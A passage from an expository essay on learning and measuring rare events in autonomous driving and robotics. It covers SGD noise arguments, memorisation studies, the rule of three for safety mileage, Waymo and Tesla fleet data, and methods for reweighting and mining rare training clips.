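- Noise: common examples appear at nearly every step and push in random directions. Only about 1/√d of each push lies along the direction that matters. Random pushes partly cancel, so after T steps they add up to about √T times the size of one, or √(T/d).

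The ratio of signal to noise is pT divided by √(T/d), which equals p√(Td). For the network to learn the case reliably, this ratio has to be at least about 1:

T ≳ 1 / (d × p²)

Suppose d is 1,000 in the running example. The first fallen motorcyclist appears after about a million training steps, but the network needs about a billion steps, which include about a thousand such cases, to learn the right response. A billion clips are 5.6 million hours of driving, which would take the fleet about 18 months to record, compared with half a day for a million clips.

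The result depends heavily on d. Learning takes at least 1/p steps, because the case has to appear, and noise raises this to 1/(dp²) only when p is smaller than 1/d. With d = 1,000, that means cases rarer than one in a thousand. If d were a million, the two requirements would be equal for the fallen motorcyclist, and noise would add no steps.

The essay gives no estimate of d for a real driving network, and knowing the number of inputs would not be enough to determine it. In the construction, the noise spreads evenly over all d directions. But clips of a fallen motorcyclist share roads, vehicles and weather with ordinary clips, so the noise from ordinary driving may be concentrated in the directions that matter for the rare case. The effective d would then be much smaller than the number of inputs, and the noise would hinder learning the rare case more.

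Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then combine their formula with the Zipf distribution. The resulting exponent is (b − 1)/(2b), exactly half of Hutter's:

| b | Exponent from coverage alone | Data for a hundredfold cut | Exponent with ambiguity | Data for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1,000 times | 0.33 | 1 million times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10,000 times | 0.25 | 100 million times |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 10^10 times | 0.1 | 10^20 times |

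The last row reproduces the exponent of 0.1 that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute to language models. But they chose b = 1.25 as an illustration and did not measure it in real driving. They also describe b = 2 as typical of natural language, whereas Hutter puts word frequencies close to b = 1, as do Kunstner and Bach. The agreement with the language studies is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

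*Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (2026) gives some independent support for the mechanism. It analyses SGD on a linear model with one rare feature and several common ones. On examples that contain the rare feature, part of the error comes from noise and grows with the number of common features, even if those features don't affect the right answer.

### Is the limit fundamental?

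In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's construction, each rare case always has the same input and the same label, so a lookup table would learn it from a single exposure. The information is in the data after about 1/p examples, and the remaining steps are needed only because the learner uses SGD. This contradicts their conclusion that long tails and ambiguity together create "fundamental information-theoretic limits". Such a limit would apply to every learning method, because the data would not contain enough information.

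The derivation also has a gap, because the noise argument applies only before the neurons have specialised, and the essay does not work out how long that stage of training lasts. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write down for their network, the neuron that handles a rare case is switched off whenever a common example comes in, so it gets no gradient and common examples cannot add noise to its parameters. The essay reports no training runs on the construction, and it presents its claim that deeper networks would do even worse as a conjecture.

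Noisy labels do not have to slow learning in this way. When Hutter extended his lookup table to noisy labels by averaging the answers for each case separately, the error gained a term that shrinks as 1/n, but the exponent for the long tail did not change. In the Mobileye construction, noise slows learning because common and rare cases share parameters.

Sharing parameters does not always stop a model from learning rare features either. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied a linear model in which each example contains a few features from a long-tailed list. They ran gradient descent on a fixed dataset until the model fitted the examples as well as possible. The model learned nearly all the features that had appeared in the data, including many that had appeared exactly once. Up to logarithmic factors, the error fell with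 the exponent (b − 1)/b, the same as for coverage alone. With noisy labels and b above 2, the error on a feature seen once was no larger than the noise in a single label. The proof relies on few examples containing more than one rare feature, which keeps rare features from being confused with each other.

The model could also handle combinations of rare features that had never appeared together. Zhou and colleagues found the same ability in some neural networks. They trained networks to add three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest digit in the training data. Networks that first processed each digit separately gave good answers for unseen combinations, while a network that took in all three images at once did much worse. A further test included handwritten characters that each appeared only once in training. Networks that memorised the training data could add combinations of these characters,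 but networks did much worse when a penalty on large parameters kept them from memorising.

These results support a narrower claim than Mobileye's. A single pass of plain SGD through ordinary driving data may need far more than 1/p clips to learn a rare case, particularly if the common clips are ambiguous and resemble the rare ones. Changing the optimiser may help with dilution, but Adam cannot separate noise from signal when both affect the same parameters. Replaying the rare clip more often would increase the signal directly, but someone has to find the clip first. Mobileye's essay ends by pointing to Meteor, the company's own remedy.

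### Learning from a single image

If networks always needed thousands of examples of a rare case, removing one training image would make no difference to their answers. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found that it often does. They were testing Feldman's theory that networks have to memorise unusual examples to reach high accuracy on long-tailed data. They define memorisation as a difference between two probabilities:

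memorisation of an example = chance that a network labels it correctly after training on it − chance that a network labels it correctly after training without it

Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, because retraining a network for every image would have taken millions of runs. For each image, they compared the accuracy of the networks trained on it with that of the networks trained without it. The difference is near zero for a typical photograph of a bee, because other bee photographs are enough for a network to recognise it, and near 1 for a very unusual or mislabelled one.

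About 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The researchers also found 1,462 test images for which at least one training image, on its own, raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large.

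The effect was stronger on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images, accuracy on the test images that depended on them fell from 72% to 45%. Those test images accounted for nearly all of the overall accuracy loss.

A network can therefore learn something useful from a single example, although it processes that example many times during training. The example mainly helps with others like it. Most of the influential pairs looked very similar, and the strongest were usually near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. A single clip of a fallen motorcyclist in daylight might help with another one in daylight but not with one at night. Feldman's theory also implies that when a kind of example appears only once, the training method cannot distinguish it from a labelling error, so it has to memorise both.

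Zheng and Jiang later confirmed the theory on language tasks, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) tested it on images, with mixed results. The researchers gave every training image an extra, meaningless label and added a small output layer to predict this label from the network's internal activity, which is possible only if the activity identifies the individual image. They could suppress memorisation by penalising the network whenever the layer succeeded.

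On CIFAR-100 this reduced accuracy on new images, as Feldman's theory predicts. On ImageNet, with a different type of network, it raised accuracy by 1.5% to a peak of 68.5%. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when the training data contain too few examples of each kind and hurts when they contain enough. The gain on ImageNet offers limited reassurance about safety, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy on rare images falls.

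### Facts that language models seldom see

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models answer quiz questions more accurately when more training documents mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the documents that the team checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

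People given the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that rare facts are not simply harder. To test whether the number of relevant documents affects a model's accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions about rare facts because both versions did badly on them. The experiment therefore confirms that repetition helps, but provides little evidence about the effect of the first few exposures.

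The team extrapolated from models of different sizes and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is more than five million times as many as the largest version they tested. The forecast has proved too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as recalled if the model could also answer separate questions about it. The strongest models stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

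For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, rarity made little difference to storage and a large difference to recall:

| | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly, out of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled after intermediate reasoning, out of those stored | about 96% | about 83% |

The two studies measure rarity differently. Calderon and colleagues used page views, but even a seldom-read Wikipedia page may have been copied many times in the training text. Their facts may therefore be less rare than the rarest ones in Kandpal and colleagues' study, and much less rare than a one-in-a-million road scene. Model size still matters. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts the model had failed to store fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion.

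Even so, the results show that many of large models' errors on rare facts come from failing to use information the models already have. If driving networks behave the same way, a car may fail to brake for a fallen motorcyclist even though its network retains usable information from similar scenes in training. Adding more clips of such scenes would then be only one possible fix.

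## How long real robots must run to meet and to measure rare events

A car has to drive past a fallen motorcyclist and record the encounter before a network can learn from it. This requires only one encounter, but showing that the trained car almost never mishandles such encounters requires thousands, and so thousands of times as much driving.

### Waiting for the first encounter

If every clip has the same probability p of showing a situation, regardless of what the other clips show, two formulas describe the wait:

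expected number of clips up to the first encounter = 1/p

chance of no encounter in n clips = (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small

For the fallen motorcyclist, the expected wait is a million clips, or 5,600 hours. A car averaging 25 miles per hour covers about 139,000 miles in that time. Half of all cars would have their first encounter within about 96,000 miles, but one in 20 would still not have had one after 416,000. A long wait doesn't make an encounter more likely, so a car that has gone 400,000 miles without one still has an expected 139,000 miles to go.

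Dangers are concentrated in particular places and seasons, so p differs from road to road. A fleet that never leaves a warm city will not meet black ice however far it drives, and a million more miles on familiar streets may expose it to fewer new dangers than a short trip somewhere unfamiliar. Waymo acknowledges that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road".

### The rule of three

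Suppose a car mishandles a fraction q of its encounters with fallen motorcyclists. The chance that it gets through m encounters without a failure is (1 − q)^m. Statisticians usually rule out a value of q if it would give such a clean record a chance of less than 5%. The borderline case is:

1. (1 − q)^m = 0.05
2. m × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. m ≈ 3/q, because ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small

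This is the rule of three. After m trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/m with 95% confidence.

To show that the car fails in at most one encounter in 1,000, engineers therefore need 3,000 encounters without a failure. At the assumed p, that takes about 417 million miles. The fleet of 1,000 cars from the earlier example would take about four and a half years to drive that far. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 encounters.

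The same miles can be used to test for many dangers at once. If there were 300 kinds of danger, each as rare as the fallen motorcyclist, 417 million miles would supply about 3,000 encounters with each. But in the harder of Koopman's two cases, each kind of surprise appears only once per 100 billion miles, so 3,000 encounters would take 300 trillion miles. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* puts all driving in the United States at nearly 3 trillion miles a year. At that rate, the proof would take about a century.

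Nobody can prove safety in this way for each rare situation separately. The practical alternative is to measure the total rate of a harm, such as deaths, across all situations.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND, an American research organisation, how far a self-driving fleet must drive to show that its death rate is no higher than the US rate. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death per 92 million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

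The 275 million miles are a minimum, enough only if the fleet has no fatal crashes. A fleet with half the human death rate would still have a 78% chance of at least one fatal crash over that distance, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would have a 26% chance. After one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Estimating the death rate precisely takes far more driving. If a fleet has had x deaths, the standard deviation of the count is about √x, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √x, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. For a margin of 20%, x has to be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive. A car ten times as safe would need ten times the distance to reach 96 deaths.

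Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet that really is safer than people must drive to show it. They required an 80% chance that the test would detect the improvement. Their results, all at 95% confidence, are:

| Goal | Miles for deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Miles for reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Miles for reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures at all, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
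| Estimate a rate near the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the improvement in the death rate were 5% instead of 20%, the last goal would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock regard these figures as optimistic because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. But many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If a fleet needs decades to match the human rate, that rate may have changed by then.

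### What today's fleets have driven

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a driver, more than 150 times the distance Google's cars had covered by 2015. In late October, Sundar Pichai, the head of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, put the total above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese news report. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), a report in the Spanish newspaper El Español, gives the growth as 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, the two totals are consistent only if the August figure was well above 200 million or Pichai's includes miles with a person at the wheel.

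Waymo therefore appears to have passed 275 million miles. That distance would show that its death rate is no higher than the human one only if no crash involving its cars had killed anyone. At the 2013 human rate, 300 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, too few to give a useful estimate of the rate. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need 44 years to drive 8.8 billion miles.

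Waymo's 300 million miles exceed every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, so its record can support a meaningful comparison with human drivers on both. Kalra and Paddock's benchmarks imply about 71 reported injuries for each death, but dividing a fleet's injury count by 71 would correctly estimate its deaths only if its crashes were as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers. They may not be, because software may make different mistakes at different speeds.

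Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles to prove their cars safe before selling them. Waymo's mileage is consistent with this, because the company accumulated most of it by carrying passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had said that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many such cars were in use. Kalra and Paddock therefore called for pilot schemes, rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, and testing methods that need fewer miles, such as simulation.

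A large total mileage can also hide a weakness in one kind of situation. In November 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers on freeways without a driver when repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene. The company then paused these rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The relevant count here is the number of construction zones the cars have driven through, which may be small on freeways even for a fleet with hundreds of millions of miles.

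### Supervised and driverless miles

Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the company did not explain whether this included rides with a human supervisor. Waymo took ten years to reach the same distance on public roads. Tesla's customers have driven far more miles using the company's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), than either robotaxi fleet has driven.

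With that system, the car steers, brakes and chooses lanes all the way to the destination. The driver has to watch the road and take over at once if the car hesitates or does something unexpected, as Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe. The crash rate of supervised cars therefore depends on two things:

crash rate = rate of dangerous errors by the system × chance that the driver fails to correct one

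If the system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver corrects 999 out of 1,000, the car will crash about once every 10 million miles. Without the driver, it would crash a thousand times as often. A much better system with an inattentive driver could have the same record, so we cannot tell from the crash count alone whether the driver is still needed.

Counting the driver's interventions helps, but it is uncertain how many of them prevented a crash, because drivers sometimes take over when the car would have coped. Developers can analyse an intervention afterwards to work out whether a crash would have followed, but the answer depends on assumptions about what other road users would have done. Drivers also decide when to switch the system on, so if they avoid using it in snow or heavy traffic, the recorded miles will be easier than average.

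These objections apply much less to finding rare events than to proving safety. The cameras record a fallen motorcyclist whether or not someone is holding the wheel. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that interventions are useful training signals because they mark moments when a person disagreed with the system, and nobody has to label every frame by hand. A large supervised fleet is therefore an excellent way to find rare events. At the assumed p, it would record about 7,200 encounters with fallen motorcyclists in a billion miles, including what the driver or supervised car did next.

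Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo calls the idea of gradually improving driver assistance until it becomes full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has an interest in that view. Still, only driverless miles can show what happens when nobody in the car is ready to correct a mistake.

### Why a software update partly resets the count

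The rule of three assumes the same failure rate in every trial. Companies keep changing their driving software, so a total built up over several years combines the records of many versions, most of which are no longer in use. Those versions may have had different failure rates.

Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and its operator releases new software every six weeks. Each version covers about 23 million miles. If nobody dies, the rule of three shows only that this version's death rate is below about 13 per 100 million miles, a limit 12 times the human benchmark. To count miles from earlier versions as well, the operator has to assume that the updates did not make the car more dangerous. That assumption is often reasonable, but the mileage does not prove it. Kalra and Paddock warned that as the cars improve, it will take many millions of miles to verify a change in their performance.

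Updating the car makes only part of the evidence from earlier miles obsolete. Those miles remain good evidence of how often each situation occurs, because the update does not change the roads. Engineers can also test the new version on situations that the old one recorded, although a recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to different behaviour.

How much of the old record carries over also depends on the design of the software. In a traditional modular system, separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. Engineers can replace one program and leave the others unchanged. Since 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla has used a single network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. Retraining such a network to handle construction zones can change any of its parameters, including those it uses for pedestrians. Miles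 driven with the old version are then weaker evidence about the new one, even in situations where the engineers did not mean to change the car's behavior.

### Robots without fleets

Other robots have much less experience. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, by Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018), warned that robots in uncontrolled surroundings would inevitably meet objects and conditions missing from their training data. A car company can collect such cases by driving, but to collect them with a robot arm, someone usually has to build the robot, find it a place to work and operate it by remote control.

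Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimated how far behind this leaves robotics. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, compared two amounts of data:

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, which is a model that handles both. This figure comes from standard conversions of words and images into time.
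2. The largest reported dataset of people operating robots by remote control held about one year of data. Many people and robots had collected it in parallel in less than a year.

At that rate, collecting as much robot data as the models have text and images would take about 100,000 years.

The estimate conveys the size of the gap well but is a poor forecast. Collection can speed up, and 10,000 robots recording day and night would gather 100,000 years of data in ten years. The gap also depends on how fast people read, and would halve if they read twice as fast, even though robots would need the same amount of data. No one has shown that a robot needs as much experience as a vision-language model. The robot-arm studies described earlier found that varied demonstrations were worth far more than additional hours of similar ones.

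Later collections are already much larger than one year. The table converts hours to years of continuous operation, and assumes an average speed of 25 miles per hour for Waymo's total mileage:

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest remote-control dataset in Goldberg's estimate | about 8,800 | 1 |
| Ambi Robotics, package-sorting robots | about 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist AI, manipulation data | more than 270,000 | 31 |
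| Waymo's scaling study | 447,000 | 51 |
| All of Waymo's driving, at 300 million miles | about 12 million | about 1,400 |
| Text and images for a large vision-language model | about 880 million | 100,000 |

Generalist AI's collection has about 30 times as many hours as the one Goldberg based the estimate on, but it is still small for finding rare events. Suppose a hazard, such as a child reaching into a gripper as it closes, arises once in 100,000 hours of ordinary use. A dataset of 8,800 hours would have an 8% chance of containing one such event, and a dataset of 270,000 hours would contain about three. These figures assume that the robots worked in ordinary homes with children present. Data recorded by trained operators in a laboratory would probably contain none.

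Goldberg expects the best data to come from robots that do paid work with varied objects, such as sorting packages. Engineers can make these robots reliable enough to sell by combining learned components with conventional programming, and then use the recordings to teach them related skills. Goldberg considers two other sources less useful. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but software cannot yet recover precise finger and object movements from it. Factories run thousands of robots around the clock, but they save little of the data, and most of those robots repeat a single movement.

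The shortage of real data matters less for teaching drones to fly because, as Goldberg points out, simulated flight is realistic enough for training. Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Even for drones, though, only real flights over the places where a delivery drone will work can show how often it will meet an overhead wire or a person standing where it needs to land.

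Surgical robots mostly reproduce the hand movements of a surgeon at a console, so their operating hours, like supervised miles, measure the safety of the surgeon and the machine together. To show that an autonomous stitching robot seriously injures at most one patient in 10,000, a company would need 30,000 operations without such an injury. Operations in which a surgeon guided the instruments would not count.

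### Where failures enter the record

An hour of data can contribute to a measured failure rate only if a failure during that hour would have been recorded and kept. Robotaxis meet this condition. Waymo runs a separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, over the millions of miles its cars drive each week to detect bad driving, including faults that did not lead to a crash. An automatic critic can still miss failures.

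Ambi's robots also record their failures. Goldberg reports that they drop a package a few times an hour and that people then help out, as Waymo's remote operators do when a car's software has low confidence about how to proceed. The robots have sorted more than 100 million packages in 22 years of combined operation, or about 520 an hour. At three drops an hour, they would fail on roughly one package in 170, and the company could measure that rate to within 20% in about 32 hours of operation. A dropped package costs little, so the robots can keep working and improving while they still fail. But the drops give Ambi almost no information about how often the robots harm people, which should be many thousands of times rarer.

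Data for imitation learning are different because they are meant to show the right action. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, engineers first train systems like Tesla's on a dataset selected for good driving. Difficult cases from the fleet, and artificial ones, are added only in the second stage. Operators of robot arms repeat a task to demonstrate how to do it, so a recording of a spilled glass is usually discarded as a mistake.

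Human demonstrations cannot establish the failure rate of a policy trained on them, however many there are. By the rule of three, a million hours of robot operation without an injury would normally show that injuries occur less than once in about 330,000 hours. But if a person chose every movement during those hours, that limit applies only to the person's control of the robot, because the policy has not yet been run.

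## Finding and reweighting rare cases in recorded data

Once a fleet has recorded a fallen motorcyclist and someone has found the clip, engineers can train the network on it more often than such events occur on the road. This needs no further driving, but the network learns less from copies of one clip than from the same number of different clips.

### Reweighting and resampling

Suppose a training set has N examples in K classes, with n examples in a particular class. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that is larger for smaller classes. The usual choice makes every class count equally:

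weight of each example in the class = N / (K × n)

Resampling leaves the loss alone and changes how often the computer draws each example:

chance of drawing a particular example in the class = 1 / (K × n)

Reweighting and resampling produce the same gradient on average, but with resampling the gradient varies less from batch to batch. If ten of ten million clips show a fallen motorcyclist and the rest form a single "ordinary" class, reweighting gives each rare clip a weight of 500,000 and each ordinary clip a weight of about 0.5. With batches of 1,000 clips, about 999 out of 1,000 batches contain no fallen motorcyclist, and in the remaining batch one clip has about 1,000 times the weight of all the others combined. Resampling puts about 500 fallen motorcyclists in every batch, or about 50 copies of each of the ten clips.

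Neither method adds information. Statisticians measure how much a weighted dataset is worth by its effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size here is 40. If losses vary equally in both classes, the weighted average loss over ten million clips is as noisy as a plain average over 40. Each rare clip accounts for 5% of the training objective, so one wrong label among the ten would distort training considerably.

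The network can also memorise ten particular riders on ten particular roads. Those clips then produce almost no gradient, so even a very large weight has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to reduce the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. This did little by itself, because the networks already fitted the rare training images. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points when the researchers also stopped the networks from fitting the training data so closely, for instance with a strong penalty on large parameters. But a similar penalty made networks worse at rare characters in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

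With ten examples, it is also hard to tell whether the training worked. If engineers keep five clips for testing and the network handles all five, they can rule out only failure rates above 45%.

Reweighting makes the network worse on common cases by causing false alarms. A network trained on equally weighted classes responds as if half of all clips showed a fallen motorcyclist. Suppose one ordinary clip in 10,000 looks more like a fallen rider than an ordinary road, perhaps because a tarpaulin is lying in the lane. The car would brake for about 100 such clips for every real rider, or once every 56 hours of driving, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

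A smaller weight is therefore better. If missing a rider does 1,000 times as much harm as braking for nothing, giving each clip with a rider 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary clip minimises expected harm. The effective sample size is then about five million, compared with 40 when the weight is a million. In 2019, Cui and colleagues proposed another moderate scheme, in which the weight is proportional to (1 − β) / (1 − β^n), where n is the number of examples in the class and β is slightly below 1. When β is 0.999, an example from a class of ten gets about 100 times the weight of one from a class of ten million.

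Mild versions of both methods are routine. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) trained a model to generate video of how a traffic scene will develop. The researchers repeated every clip of a turn five times, which reduced straight driving to 37% of the training data. They also gave extra weight to the parts of each image that contained other road users, because the background would otherwise have dominated the loss.

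Liu and Feng argue that rebalancing data cannot solve the problem of rare events in driving. They write that it usually works for imbalances below 1,000 to 1, but that imbalances in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to one. For the larger figure they cite Kalra and Paddock, who counted miles between crashes rather than examples in each class. Labeled classes in public datasets are much less imbalanced. Tsujimoto (2025) reports in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* that nuScenes contains 493,322 cars and 11,859 bicycles, a ratio of about 42 to 1.

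The number of rare examples matters as well as the ratio. If one clip in a million shows a fallen motorcyclist, an archive of ten billion clips contains about 10,000 such clips, which is plenty for resampling. An archive of 10,000 clips would contain only about ten, even if the rate were one in 1,000. A large enough archive can therefore make even a severe imbalance manageable, provided that engineers can find the rare clips in it.

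### Scoring rarity without naming it

Class weights are no use for rare members of a common class, such as oddly shaped vehicles, unless someone has already sorted them into a class of their own. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, developed a way to find them automatically. They worked at Waymo and used its public dataset of 1,150 scenes, each 20 seconds long. They kept the labels for a tenth of the training scenes, hid the rest, and proceeded as follows:

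1. They trained a vehicle detector on the labelled tenth and ran it on all the scenes.
2. For each detected vehicle, they extracted the list of numbers that represents it inside the network.
3. They fitted a second model that estimates the probability density of such lists. The rarity score is −log(density), so a vehicle unlike the others gets a high score.
4. They filtered out vehicles that were far away or that returned few points to the car's laser scanner, because more data cannot make a hidden vehicle visible.
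5. They revealed the human labels for the 1,268 top-scoring vehicles, about 3% of those remaining, and a separate program labelled everything else.
6. They retrained the detector on all of this.

To check the result, they treated vehicles of more than seven metres as the rare group. Average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards a detector for finding real vehicles and penalises false detections:

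| Human labels used | Average precision, large vehicles | Average precision, regular vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the scenes | 0.419 | 0.910 |
| A tenth of the scenes, plus the 3% selected for rarity | 0.571 | 0.909 |
| All scenes | 0.602 | 0.900 |

Jiang and colleagues report a relative gain of 30.97% on rare objects, calculated from a baseline of 0.436. Their detailed results list the baseline as 0.419, which would make the gain 36%. With either baseline, a small number of well-chosen labels closed most of the gap with almost no loss in performance on regular vehicles.

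Labelling the detector's worst mistakes did not help. In a comparison without the separate labelling program, the detector scored 0.378 on large vehicles before any extra labels. People then labelled 3% of the remaining vehicles for the training data. The score fell to 0.355 when those vehicles were chosen at random and to 0.341 when the choice favoured the detector's mistakes, but rose to 0.483 when the choice followed the rarity score. Many of the mistakes involved distant or hidden vehicles, which are hard to detect for reasons other than rarity.

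The study provides less evidence about dangers as rare as the fallen motorcyclist. Regular vehicles made up 96% of the total, so about one vehicle in 26 counted as rare. The method also scores only objects that the detector has found, so a person lying in the road gets no score if the detector misses them.

### Mining with vision-language models

More recent work uses vision-language models to describe what a clip contains, so engineers can ask for a particular kind of object. Tsujimoto cut out objects from more than 40,000 nuScenes images, picked about 10,000 that looked unusual, and had a small vision-language model caption them. A program then matched the captions to a list of concepts. Tsujimoto compared detectors trained on equal amounts of data, a fifth of the full training set in each case. Half of the selected set was random, and the other half focused on motorcycles and bicycles:

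| Training data | Motorcycles | Bicycles | Buses | Average over ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 31.1 | 7.5 | 59.7 | 43.3 |
| Selected fifth | 34.6 | 11.2 | 58.1 | 44.7 |
| Full dataset | 55.3 | 37.4 | 66.2 | 56.3 |

The scores are average precision in per cent. Selection improved the detection of both targets and slightly worsened that of buses. But it gave only about a seventh of the full dataset's improvement on motorcycles and an eighth of its improvement on bicycles. When Tsujimoto selected unusual objects in general, motorcycles and bicycles barely improved, so knowing which objects to look for was important in this experiment.

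Selecting rare cases is still worthwhile where more ordinary data has stopped helping. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *World Engine* that performance on rare, dangerous cases levels off quickly as ordinary driving data grows. According to Jeon and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones.

Larger models can now judge whole scenes. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of long-tail driving, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro describes each 30-second clip, checks for unusual elements and assesses whether they affect the car. It then scores the clip from 1 for routine driving to 10 for an extremely rare hazard. The driving company Motional, whose fleet supplied the recordings, says that people and models verified the dataset's 20,000 clips. But Gemini receives only one frame per second from the front camera, so it can miss a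 hazard that appears briefly or comes from the side.

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a simpler method, scoring a scene's rarity by how seldom its individual elements occur in the whole collection. This can miss rare combinations of common elements. Koopman's construction worker with a hand on a stop sign would get a low score, because people, poles and stop signs are all common.

### Selecting clips inside the car

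A large fleet records far more video than it can upload, so each car has to select which video to send. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent granted by the European Patent Office, describes how small programs called trigger classifiers can do this.

Engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand images of what they want to find, such as a tyre in the road, along with images that lack it. They train a small classifier on the internal activity that these images produce in the car's existing network. The company then sends the classifier to its cars over the air, without changing the driving software. Whenever the classifier's score exceeds a threshold, the car saves the images and uploads them. Extra conditions can limit uploads, for instance to one every 30 minutes or to moments just after the driver has switched off an automated feature. People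 label the uploaded images, and engineers retrain the network on them.

A trigger does not have to be very accurate. Suppose one catches nine out of ten fallen motorcyclists and wrongly selects one ordinary clip in 10,000. A million clips then yield about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real cases, so reviewers find one real case in roughly every 110 clips they watch. But building the trigger first requires a hundred examples. At the assumed p, the fleet of 1,000 cars would need eight weeks to drive past that many, with no trigger yet to pick them out. The classifier also depends on the existing network's internal activity, which may carry little information about an object the network has never learned to recognise.

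Driver takeovers can be used to find rare cases without describing them in advance. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, counts takeovers among the most useful signals for further training, along with near misses and rule violations. But takeovers can reveal only the dangers that drivers notice.

The patent includes no measurements of how well triggers work. Liu and Feng noted a similar lack of detail about Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares the software's decisions with the driver's. Other companies disclose little more. The American electric carmaker Rivian says its vehicles send "pre-tagged instances" to its servers for automatic labelling. Its chief executive told Fortune (2025) that a "carefully designed data policy" identifies important events.

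### Meteor and scenario boosting

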